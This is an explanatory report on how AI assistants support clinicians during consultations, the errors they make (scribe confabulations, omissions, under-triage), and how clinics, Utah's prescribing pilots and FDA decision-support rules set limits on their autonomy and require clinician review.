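# Safety and oversight limits for AI assistants that support doctors during patient consultations

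## How AI assistants work in a consultation and how they can harm a patient

An AI assistant for medical consultations is a program that does part of the work around a meeting between a patient and a clinician (a doctor, nurse practitioner or other health worker who treats patients). Some question the patient beforehand. Others answer the clinician's questions, check the plan for the patient's care or write the notes. Like ChatGPT, most now run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of writing to generate text.

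A clinician-facing assistant gives its output to the health worker, while a patient-facing assistant gives it directly to the patient. A supervised tool's output can affect a patient only after a clinician accepts it. An autonomous agent advises a patient or acts on their care without a clinician approving each step. A patient-facing assistant need not be autonomous. For example, a chatbot can interview a patient at home and pass the answers to a doctor, who decides everything that follows.

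Clinicians already use these assistants widely. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February of that year. It found that 72% used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care (39%), while 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* reports that about 40% of UK general practitioners (GPs) have said they used software that listens to the visit and drafts the note.

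The largest count of use covers one product, OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a summary of a paper in the journal JAMA. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, as the blog post Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) noted. Doctors are least likely to spot a wrong answer to these questions. Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the JAMA paper, which measured use but not how often the answers were right.

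### The stages of a consultation and the assistants at each

A consultation has five stages, though doctors often go back and forth between them. In the history, the doctor asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and allergies. In the examination, the doctor looks, listens, feels and measures. In the assessment, the doctor judges what is wrong, usually as a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The plan sets out tests, treatment and when the patient should return. The note records all of this for whoever sees the patient next.

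The history-taking chatbot is used first, often before the patient arrives. It bases each question on the answers so far and ends with a summary for the doctor. A clinic can supervise it in two ways. Under live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation and can stop it. Under delayed sign-off, which researchers call asynchronous oversight, a clinician reviews the findings after the conversation and before any advice reaches the patient. The type of supervision matters most where the chatbot could go beyond collecting answers and give individualized medical advice, which is a diagnosis or a recommendation for tests or treatment tailored to one patient.

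The clinician still does the physical examination. A text-based assistant receives the findings only if someone types them or says them aloud, so if a doctor hears a crackle in the lung and doesn't mention it, the assistant has incomplete information about the case.

During the assessment and the plan, the doctor may query a reference tool such as OpenEvidence. These tools commonly search a library of journals and guidelines for relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer, with citations, from those passages and from what it learned in training. The search keeps answers current and gives the doctor sources to check, but the model can still misinterpret a passage. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found no invented citations but did find answers that misinterpreted correctly cited sources.

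A background checker reads the record while the clinician fills it in and raises an alert without being asked, for example when a drug conflicts with an allergy or the diagnosis does not fit the recorded findings. In urgent care, AI-assisted workflows have cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026).

Both the reference tool and the checker are clinical decision support, which is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. How the law treats such software depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker states. Two products that use the same model can therefore face different rules.

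An ambient scribe is software that transcribes the consultation and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a note for the clinician to correct and sign. It may mishear a word or summarize a correct transcript badly. Some of what happens in the room also never enters the transcript. The Edinburgh researchers, who reviewed 27 articles, found that scribes can miss facial expressions, gestures and the patient's emotional state.

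### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the text so far (instructions, patient record, doctor's question), it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of an answer made of tokens w1, w2, w3, ... is P(w1 | input) × P(w2 | input, w1) × P(w3 | input, w1, w2) and so on. Training sets these probabilities, first by having the model predict large amounts of existing text and then by rewarding answers that graders prefer. Both stages favour true statements much of the time, because true statements are common in good medical writing and graders like them. But no term in the formula represents whether a sentence is true of this patient. Because each token depends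 on the ones before it, an early mistake also makes later sentences that agree with it more likely.

The result can be a confabulation, often called a hallucination, which is a plausible statement that neither the model's input nor the facts support. The model may add a phrase that is common in that kind of note even though nobody said it. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case in England's National Health Service (NHS). A scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue their Prozac, but the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed the drug.

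A scribe can also omit important facts, because a summary has to drop most of what people said and nothing in the method ensures that it drops only unimportant words. In another of the NHS cases, the test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. A third kind of error is inaccuracy, such as replacing a drug with another that has a similar name. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, a study of simulated primary-care visits, sorted a scribe's errors into the same three classes. A reader can spot an invented or altered fact by reading the note carefully, but can notice an omission only by remembering the conversation or checking the transcript.

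A model learns an assured tone from textbooks, guidelines and specialists' letters, and uses it whether or not the content is right, so its tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Its token probabilities, which measure how likely each word is to come next, carry some information about uncertainty. However, they do not measure how likely a diagnosis is to be correct, and the doctor does not normally see them.

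*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 690 written medical scenarios, many of them with missing or conflicting details. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one scenario. Clinicians who rechecked a tenth of the answers found that the automatic scores were too high for empathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step. The results call for some caution because all the researchers work for a vendor, John Snow Labs, and GPT-5 did the first round of scoring while also being one of the models tested. Newer models have since replaced most of these and probably fail less often, but a clinic still cannot use a high average to predict which patient will get a failing answer.

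### How a bad output reaches the patient

An AI assistant harms a patient most directly when it makes a wrong suggestion and the doctor accepts it, for example by prescribing an unsuitable drug. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, makes this more likely, especially when the suggestion resembles many earlier ones that were good.

A danger sign that the chatbot never asks about is harder to catch than an error in its summary of the patient's answers, because the doctor has to notice that a question is missing. A doctor who takes the history in person may also forget to ask, but can still notice the patient stopping for breath in the middle of a sentence.

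An AI assistant can delay care by underrating how urgent a case is. In a test published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, a general-purpose chatbot rated 52% of emergency cases as less urgent than they were. It directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to follow-up within 24 to 48 hours. This report takes the 52% figure secondhand from Goyal's *Free, open and unaccountable?*, a white paper from the publisher Elsevier, which sells a rival product to doctors. The cases were test scenarios, so nobody was harmed. A clinic that promptly reviewed such advice would have a chance to correct it, unlike a patient alone at home.

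An assistant can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct judgement, for example when the doctor suspects the right condition but the tool ranks it low. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in consultations. The Digital Medicine Society reports that AI assistance raises clinicians' accuracy in some studies and lowers it in others, with no reliable way to predict who will benefit. In the review of OpenEvidence, by contrast, the tool more often reinforced the doctor's decision than changed it. That pattern would protect correct judgements, but it would also leave wrong ones in place and give the doctor citations to support them.

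The clearest documented case involves a false entry that was carried into later care. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, described a healthy London man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. His record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health, from around the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines and their doses. It named the source as a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The day after he opened the letter, a nurse queried the diagnosis at a routine blood test, and they found the entry together.

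Annie summarizes incoming documents and does not listen to consultations. The link between its summary and the invitation is presumed, though hard to doubt. The man spent an evening worried. Someone less sure of his own history might have been left with two serious diagnoses he didn't have and a list of drugs he had never taken.

The practice did have a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews each output before it takes effect. That person spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version. An NHS representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view seems more accurate, since a practice that processes thousands of documents will have distracted staff on some of them. Closer checking would not have helped, because the reviewer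 had already seen the error, but a safeguard at the moment of saving might have. The Digital Medicine Society notes that "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. With a human on the loop, a looser arrangement, a person monitors the system and steps in only on flagged cases. This saves more time but depends on the system flagging the right cases.

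### A fever, a cough and a penicillin allergy

An invented case illustrates these routes. A 58-year-old woman has had a fever and a cough for four days. Penicillin once gave her hives and a swollen face. She has also been getting breathless on the stairs, which she blames on poor sleep. The evening before her appointment, she answers a chatbot's questions. The next day, the doctor hears crackles over her right lung and correctly suspects pneumonia. The clinic's AI assistant drafts the history, a differential diagnosis, an antibiotic prescription and the note.

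| Draft | Error | Possible harm | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | The chatbot never asks about breathlessness. | The doctor underrates how ill she is, and hospital care comes late. | The patient, if she mentions it; a nurse who measures her oxygen level; the doctor, by asking again |
| Differential diagnosis | Viral bronchitis comes first and pneumonia fourth. | The doctor drops a correct suspicion and sends her home untreated. | The doctor, who heard the crackles; a background checker, if the crackles are in the record |
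| Antibiotic | The assistant proposes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. | A severe allergic reaction | The doctor; a background checker with access to the allergy list; the pharmacist; the patient, if she knows what amoxicillin is |
| Note | The scribe writes "no known drug allergies". | A later prescriber gives her penicillin. | The doctor, before signing; the patient, if she reads the note |

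Each row is written as if someone had caught the error in the row above. If nobody catches an error, it makes the next one more likely. When the history leaves out the patient's breathlessness, bronchitis looks more likely, and when bronchitis is at the top of the differential diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to ask about breathing. The Digital Medicine Society warns that in systems that suggest diagnoses, tests and plans in sequence, an early mistake can lead to a coherent but clinically wrong result.

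The patient appears in three of the four rows, and patients do catch such errors. Healthwatch England produced *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) because people had told their local watchdogs that scribes were putting errors into their records. But patients can correct only what they see and understand, and many people who know they are allergic to penicillin do not know that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin.

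The error in the note does no harm on the day, but it could at her next infection. The background checker and the pharmacist could have stopped the amoxicillin this time. But if the false "no known drug allergies" passes from the note into her allergy list, they will have no record of her allergy next time.

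## Deciding what the assistant may do without a clinician

In the fever-and-cough case the assistant only wrote drafts, so a person could stop each error before it hurt the patient. Most makers likewise offer their assistants as supervised tools. The usual reasons are that the law reserves diagnosis and treatment for licensed people, that a model cannot examine anyone, that its rare errors can be severe, that its best results come from simulated patients, and that someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances and take responsibility for the outcome. Some of these reasons are much better than others, and most matter a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

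### Licences, examinations and rare errors

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), US state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions. Clinics have to obey the law, but it is weak evidence about safety because legislators keep changing who may do what. Utah has recently given prescribing powers to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, an official said the state's Department of Commerce "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

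The lack of a physical examination is a better reason, at least for some tasks. The doctor in the example suspected pneumonia partly because of crackles in the patient's lung, which no chatbot could have heard. But doctors do plenty of work without examining anyone. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, notes in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient (included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The missing examination is therefore a strong reason not to diagnose pneumonia by chat, but only a weak reason not to renew a cholesterol drug that way. It still matters a little for renewals, since a patient who comes in for one may also get a blood pressure check.

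A trial of ordinary size can miss rare errors. Suppose a clinic tests an assistant on n cases and sees no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n. After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be 1.2%. After 1,250, it could be 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 prescriptions.

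The fair comparison for an assistant is with the clinicians who do the job now. Doctors also make serious errors, and no one requires a newly qualified doctor to complete 100,000 cases without one. However, a flaw in a widely used model can recur in every clinic until someone notices it, so it can affect many more patients than one doctor's bad habit.

### Results from simulated patients

The best-known results for an AI working alone come from Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), built to interview and diagnose patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. Actors played the patients and consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and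 the actors on 25 of 26. AMIE's differential diagnoses were also more accurate than the doctors'.

The researchers then gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' interviews. It diagnosed about as well from these as from transcripts of its own interviews, so AMIE and the doctors were about equally good at getting useful information from patients, and AMIE's advantage came from interpreting the answers.

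The set-up put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they rarely consult by typed chat and could not see or examine anyone. Only 10 of the 159 scenarios were designed around a patient with no new worrying condition, which is too few to show a difference between AMIE and the doctors. Such patients are much more common in real clinics, and an autonomous agent that over-diagnosed them would order many needless tests. In another test with computer-simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses got worse when the patient had low English literacy.

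A newer version of AMIE manages an illness over several visits. In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026 and summarized by Omnicuris, a medical education site, specialists compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 multi-visit scenarios. They found its overall management reasoning non-inferior, meaning no worse than the doctors' by more than a preset margin. Its treatments were more precise and followed the guidelines more closely, and it scored higher than the doctors on the harder questions in a multiple-choice test about medicines. The researchers nevertheless said it was not ready for independent clinical use. The Science Media Centre collected experts' reactions to this work and to MIRA, another new model for managing patients.

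Simulation is a sensible place to start, because a wrong answer hurts nobody. Good results there justify a supervised trial with real patients, such as the one Google has since run with AMIE in a clinic, but cannot replace it. Doctronic compared its system with board-certified clinicians on 500 real urgent-care visits by video or phone. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and a match with a clinician does not prove that either was right.

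### Who answers for the outcome

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend the clinician's role in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes at length. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. Their argument is about what happens after the diagnosis, so better test results could not refute it.

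Choosing tests, treatment and follow-up means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Suppose the woman with pneumonia is a borderline case for hospital and looks after a disabled husband at home. Her doctor can't learn from a trial how much that should count. Guidelines and trials also reflect the patients researchers studied, and many real patients have other illnesses or different goals. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook answer, and someone must be accountable when they do. Parsons and Rodman believe that a clinician who will be held accountable, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". More accurate AI would give this clinician better information, but it could never be accountable for the result.

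Part of this argument is that a patient harmed by a decision is morally owed a person who is accountable for it, however accurate AI becomes. But this does not require that person to approve every case. A medical director who writes the rules for an AI, monitors its results and switches it off when it fails is also accountable, though less directly involved in the patient's care.

The other part is a testable factual claim that clinicians with something at stake make better decisions. A personal stake can also make decisions worse, as when a doctor orders unnecessary tests for fear of a lawsuit. If patients did better under an AI's plans, judged by their own goals, this part of the argument would be much weaker.

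Parsons and Rodman also hold that a clinician really owns a decision only if they still reason about it. This condition rules out autonomous agents, as well as doctors who sign AI drafts without thinking. It also rules out an arrangement in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, in which a provider contributes only their name to the decision. Under the agreement, the state will not discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided that they never deal with the patient directly.

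The American Medical Association's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* lists judgement and accountability among five lasting responsibilities of doctors. But the framework's aim, as quoted by the Advisory Board (2026), is not to preserve every task that doctors perform today, so some tasks could move away from them.

### The case for letting AI act alone

People who want more autonomy for AI point first to patients who cannot get a doctor. Doctronic's proposal reports that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Rural areas typically have fewer than one provider per 1,000 residents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care. For some of these people, the alternative to an AI is a long wait or no treatment. Matt Pavelle, a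 co-founder of Doctronic, says that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. Pavelle has a commercial interest in this argument, but patients do have difficulty getting prescriptions.

They also object that having a doctor check every output is expensive and limits how many patients the AI can serve, because doctors' time is already scarce. Doctronic charges $4 for an AI prescription renewal and $39 for a video visit with a physician. Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to Medical Economics (2026).

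A doctor's review may not improve the AI's result. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarize the trials in *AI Consilium*. In an early, much-cited trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to work with or without GPT-4, which is now long out of date. Access to it did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial, published in 2025, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but the doctor and the AI together were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

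Two meta-analyses from 2026, which pool many such studies, found more positive results. On average, doctors with a language model did better than doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the kind of case and the study design, and the risk of bias was substantial, including from journals' tendency to publish favourable results.

These meta-analyses support giving doctors the tool, but they cannot settle whether it should act without a doctor, because they do not compare doctors using AI with AI alone. The individual trials come closer to that comparison, but a trial that finds no advantage for doctors using AI over AI alone has not proved that the two perform equally well. Goh's trials also used written cases, in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts mattered. An AI acting alone has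 to get those facts from the patient.

Still, the trend favours the AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites studies in which models did better than doctors at gathering information, choosing affordable tests and managing conditions such as diabetes. These studies do not support the assumption that a doctor always adds accuracy, so a clinic that requires review of everything on that basis needs to know which errors its doctors would catch.

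### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules while a company tests a product. Patients can still seek legal remedies for harm.

| Company | What the AI may do | What it may not do | A doctor approves beforehand | A doctor reviews afterwards |
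|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew any of about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days | Start a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | Renew maintenance drugs for mental illness | Start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, benzodiazepine or antipsychotic | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a random sample each month |
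| Nolla Health | Prescribe and refill acne treatments applied to the skin | Treat severe acne or prescribe tablets | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily; then a sample each week |

Doctronic's pilot began in January 2026. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. If they don't, or if the patient asks, a doctor takes over. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

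The list includes riskier drugs than "routine renewal" suggests. Among them are blood thinners such as apixaban, where a wrong renewal can lead to bleeding and a missed one to a stroke. The main limit on the risk is that the AI's task is narrow. A clinician has already chosen the drug and dose, and the AI only decides whether anything has changed.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The company now quotes the 97% publicly, but the second review could only raise the approval rate, because it covered only cases where the first doctor had not agreed. The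 AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers called 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, so 91% may be close to the maximum for this measure. A more serious weakness is that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might never learn of it.

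The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out the next day that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The two have since set up a joint working group.

After about three months, a status note from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

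The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether the AI should need access to the patient's existing medical record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argued against holding AI renewals to a standard that existing telehealth services do not meet. However, the changes to the pilot listed in the slides for the board include better requirements for records and continuity of care, as well as the removal of one drug.

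After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a rule that may explain why. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines in advance, which is stricter than the agreement's 250 patients. The drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors would have to approve up to 2,250 requests before the AI worked alone on all of them. Patients had made only 2,317 requests by the end of September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Accounts of the second phase also conflict. Fierce Healthcare describes a check of 10% of cases, while the agreement requires review of them all. So far the pilot has mostly tested a supervised tool and has shown little about what happens when doctors are less involved.

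Nolla's pilot, which started in September 2026, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. The AI must determine from photographs and a questionnaire whether the patient has acne, then choose a suitable treatment from those approved in advance. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes law professor Sara Gerke, who asks whether the system also needed federal permission as a medical device.

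By the calculation above, even a perfect record over a hundred patients would leave room for a serious error rate of 3%. That rate is tolerable for a skin cream, which a patient can stop using, but would not be for a blood thinner. Utah has approved two more pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercise plans, though neither had begun by early October. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. About 40 more proposals are pending.

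### Granting permission task by task

Utah's pilots grant permission for one task at a time, and a clinic can do the same. Whether a doctor should approve an action in advance depends on a simple comparison. Let e be the share of the assistant's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch, s the harm from an error that gets through, and d the cost of a review, including any harm from the delay. Advance review is worth having when

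e × c × s > d

If 1 output in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, 1,000 reviews prevent five errors. The clinic then has to decide whether preventing those five errors justifies the work of 1,000 reviews. It will rarely have exact numbers, but it can usually distinguish serious errors, such as a missed case of sepsis, from minor ones, such as a badly worded letter.

1. **Describe one action.** "Renew a listed drug at the same dose" is narrow enough to judge, while "help with prescriptions" is not.
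2. **Judge the severity.** Write down the worst plausible result if the output is wrong and nobody steps in.
3. **Judge the reversibility.** Work out who would notice the error, and whether they could undo it before it did harm.
4. **Judge how easy it is to check.** A clinician should be able to recognize a wrong output from information that the assistant did not supply.
5. **Compare the time available with the wait for a clinician.** A delay of a day is harmless for some patients and dangerous for others.

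An assistant can act alone where errors are mild or easy to undo, with a clinician checking a sample of its actions afterwards. Where an error could be severe and hard to undo, a clinician should approve the action first. Approval adds almost nothing if the clinician could not recognize the error, so for high-stakes tasks of this kind, the clinician, not the assistant, should do the work.

Sometimes the clinic should allow an assistant to escalate a case but not to close one, because wrongly sending a patient to a doctor wastes time, while wrongly reassuring them can be fatal. Legion's AI works partly in this way. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

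The clinic should also decide in advance what evidence it would need to loosen the review. Legion needs more than 98% agreement with doctors over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would have failed both, though the two companies may not count disagreements in the same way. Because a percentage counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally, a clinic should also return to full review after a single severe error. It should do the same when the model changes, because the earlier results came from the old model.

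### Six actions for the patient with a fever and a cough

The table applies the procedure to the 58-year-old woman with suspected pneumonia and a penicillin allergy.

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Checking and undoing | Time available | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take her history the evening before | Nobody learns that she is breathless. | The doctor can ask again in the morning. | One night | Alone, with compulsory questions about danger signs |
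| Tell her to seek urgent care | A needless trip | A clinician can review the chat afterwards. | Possibly very little | Alone, but it may not tell her that she can safely wait |
| Ask a nurse to measure her oxygen level | A wasted minute | The nurse can see whether the request makes sense. | Minutes | Alone |
| Rank the possible diagnoses | The doctor drops a correct suspicion of pneumonia. | The doctor can compare the list with the examination. | The length of the visit | Supervised tool |
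| Change her allergy list | A later prescriber gives her penicillin. | The error may stay hidden until her next infection. | No hurry | A clinician approves every change |
| Send the antibiotic prescription | A severe allergic reaction | The doctor can check the drug in seconds, but nobody can undo a swallowed dose. | The doctor is in the room. | A clinician approves it first |

Taking the history is the easiest of the larger tasks to hand over, since AMIE and the doctors gathered equally useful information from the actors. But this patient blames her breathlessness on poor sleep and will not mention it unless asked. A fixed list of questions about danger signs takes her a minute to answer and covers those signs even if the model would not have asked about them.

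An assistant that may recommend urgent care also needs a limit on how readily it does so. If it sent everyone with a cough to hospital, it would fill the emergency department, and patients would learn to ignore it. The clinic should count how often these recommendations prove unnecessary and adjust the threshold for making them.

For the prescription, the comparison clearly favours requiring a doctor's approval. The possible harm is severe, a doctor who knows about the allergy can spot amoxicillin at a glance, and the review delays treatment by seconds. Utah's renewals are fairly safe because a clinician has already chosen the drug, whereas no clinician has yet chosen one for this illness. Doctronic's list contains neither amoxicillin nor any other antibiotic for pneumonia.

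## Which laws and regulators require a clinician to review the output

A clinic that requires a doctor to approve every antibiotic prescription is partly following licensing law and partly setting its own rule. Medical device laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not require clinicians to check each output of an assistant. US law exempts some software from regulation if its maker designs it so that a professional can check the basis of its advice. The EU will require makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it, and will require clinics to appoint someone to oversee it.

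### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software meant to diagnose or treat disease. For many devices, the maker must give the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. In 2016 Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition of a device. The agency explains how it reads that exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. Software is exempt only if its intended use meets all four criteria:

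1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
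4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 concern what goes into the software. A single blood glucose result is medical information, as is a radiologist's written report on an X-ray. The X-ray itself is an image, and a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.

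Software fails Criterion 3 if it advises patients, or if it replaces or directs the professional's judgement. A drug-allergy alert meets the criterion, but an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, does not.

Criterion 4 makes the clinician's review part of the law. The FDA recommends that makers state the software's purpose, its users and the patients it suits. They should also list the information it needs and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and note any that are missing. The agency also recommends putting the most useful details first so that the clinician isn't overwhelmed. Makers may use other methods if they still allow independent review.

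In one of the FDA's examples, a tool ranks treatments for depression using results from a database of clinical studies. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor can see which facts the tool took from the patient's record. The FDA still considers the tool a device because the doctor cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

This criterion is hard to apply to language models. If an assistant cites a guideline, the doctor can check whether it supports the advice, but the doctor cannot follow the calculation that led from the record to the advice. Any explanation the model writes comes from the same kind of calculation, so the doctor cannot follow how it was produced either. Checking the guideline and the allergy list may well be enough for an antibiotic, but it is less clear what would count as an independent review of a diagnosis based on forty details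 in a long record.

Criterion 4 also concerns what the maker designs the software to let doctors do, so an exempt tool does not become a device just because a doctor never opens its citations. The FDA says that some makers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must catch.

Regulating software as a medical device also does not guarantee that a clinician will review its output. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. The agency had evidence from a clinical trial that the software could do this narrow task.

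### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) called unusual for changes of this size.

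The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, such software failed criterion 3, and makers had to offer a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that this was hard to apply when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules in that situation if the software meets the other criteria. The agency has not changed its reading of the statute, so a maker of single-recommendation software depends on a policy that the FDA could withdraw without a vote in Congress. The FDA does not explain how a maker should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate".

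The FDA moved its rule on time-critical decisions from criterion 3 to criterion 4 because a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Software for such decisions is still a device, but the new reason, which rests on automation bias, is better. The FDA expects this bias to increase when there is little time to consider other information. The National Law Review noticed that the first January version of the guidance still contained some wording from the old rule, and the correction removed such wording from two pages.

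The FDA does not define "time-critical", but it gives examples at the extremes. Software can avoid regulation if it estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, a tool that chooses a care pathway can avoid regulation for chronic back pain but not for back pain after an accident. Much of general practice falls between these extremes, including most fevers and coughs.

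Lawyers have generally read the update as modest. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, and Covington sees no fundamental move towards deregulation.

### Patient-facing tools and generative AI

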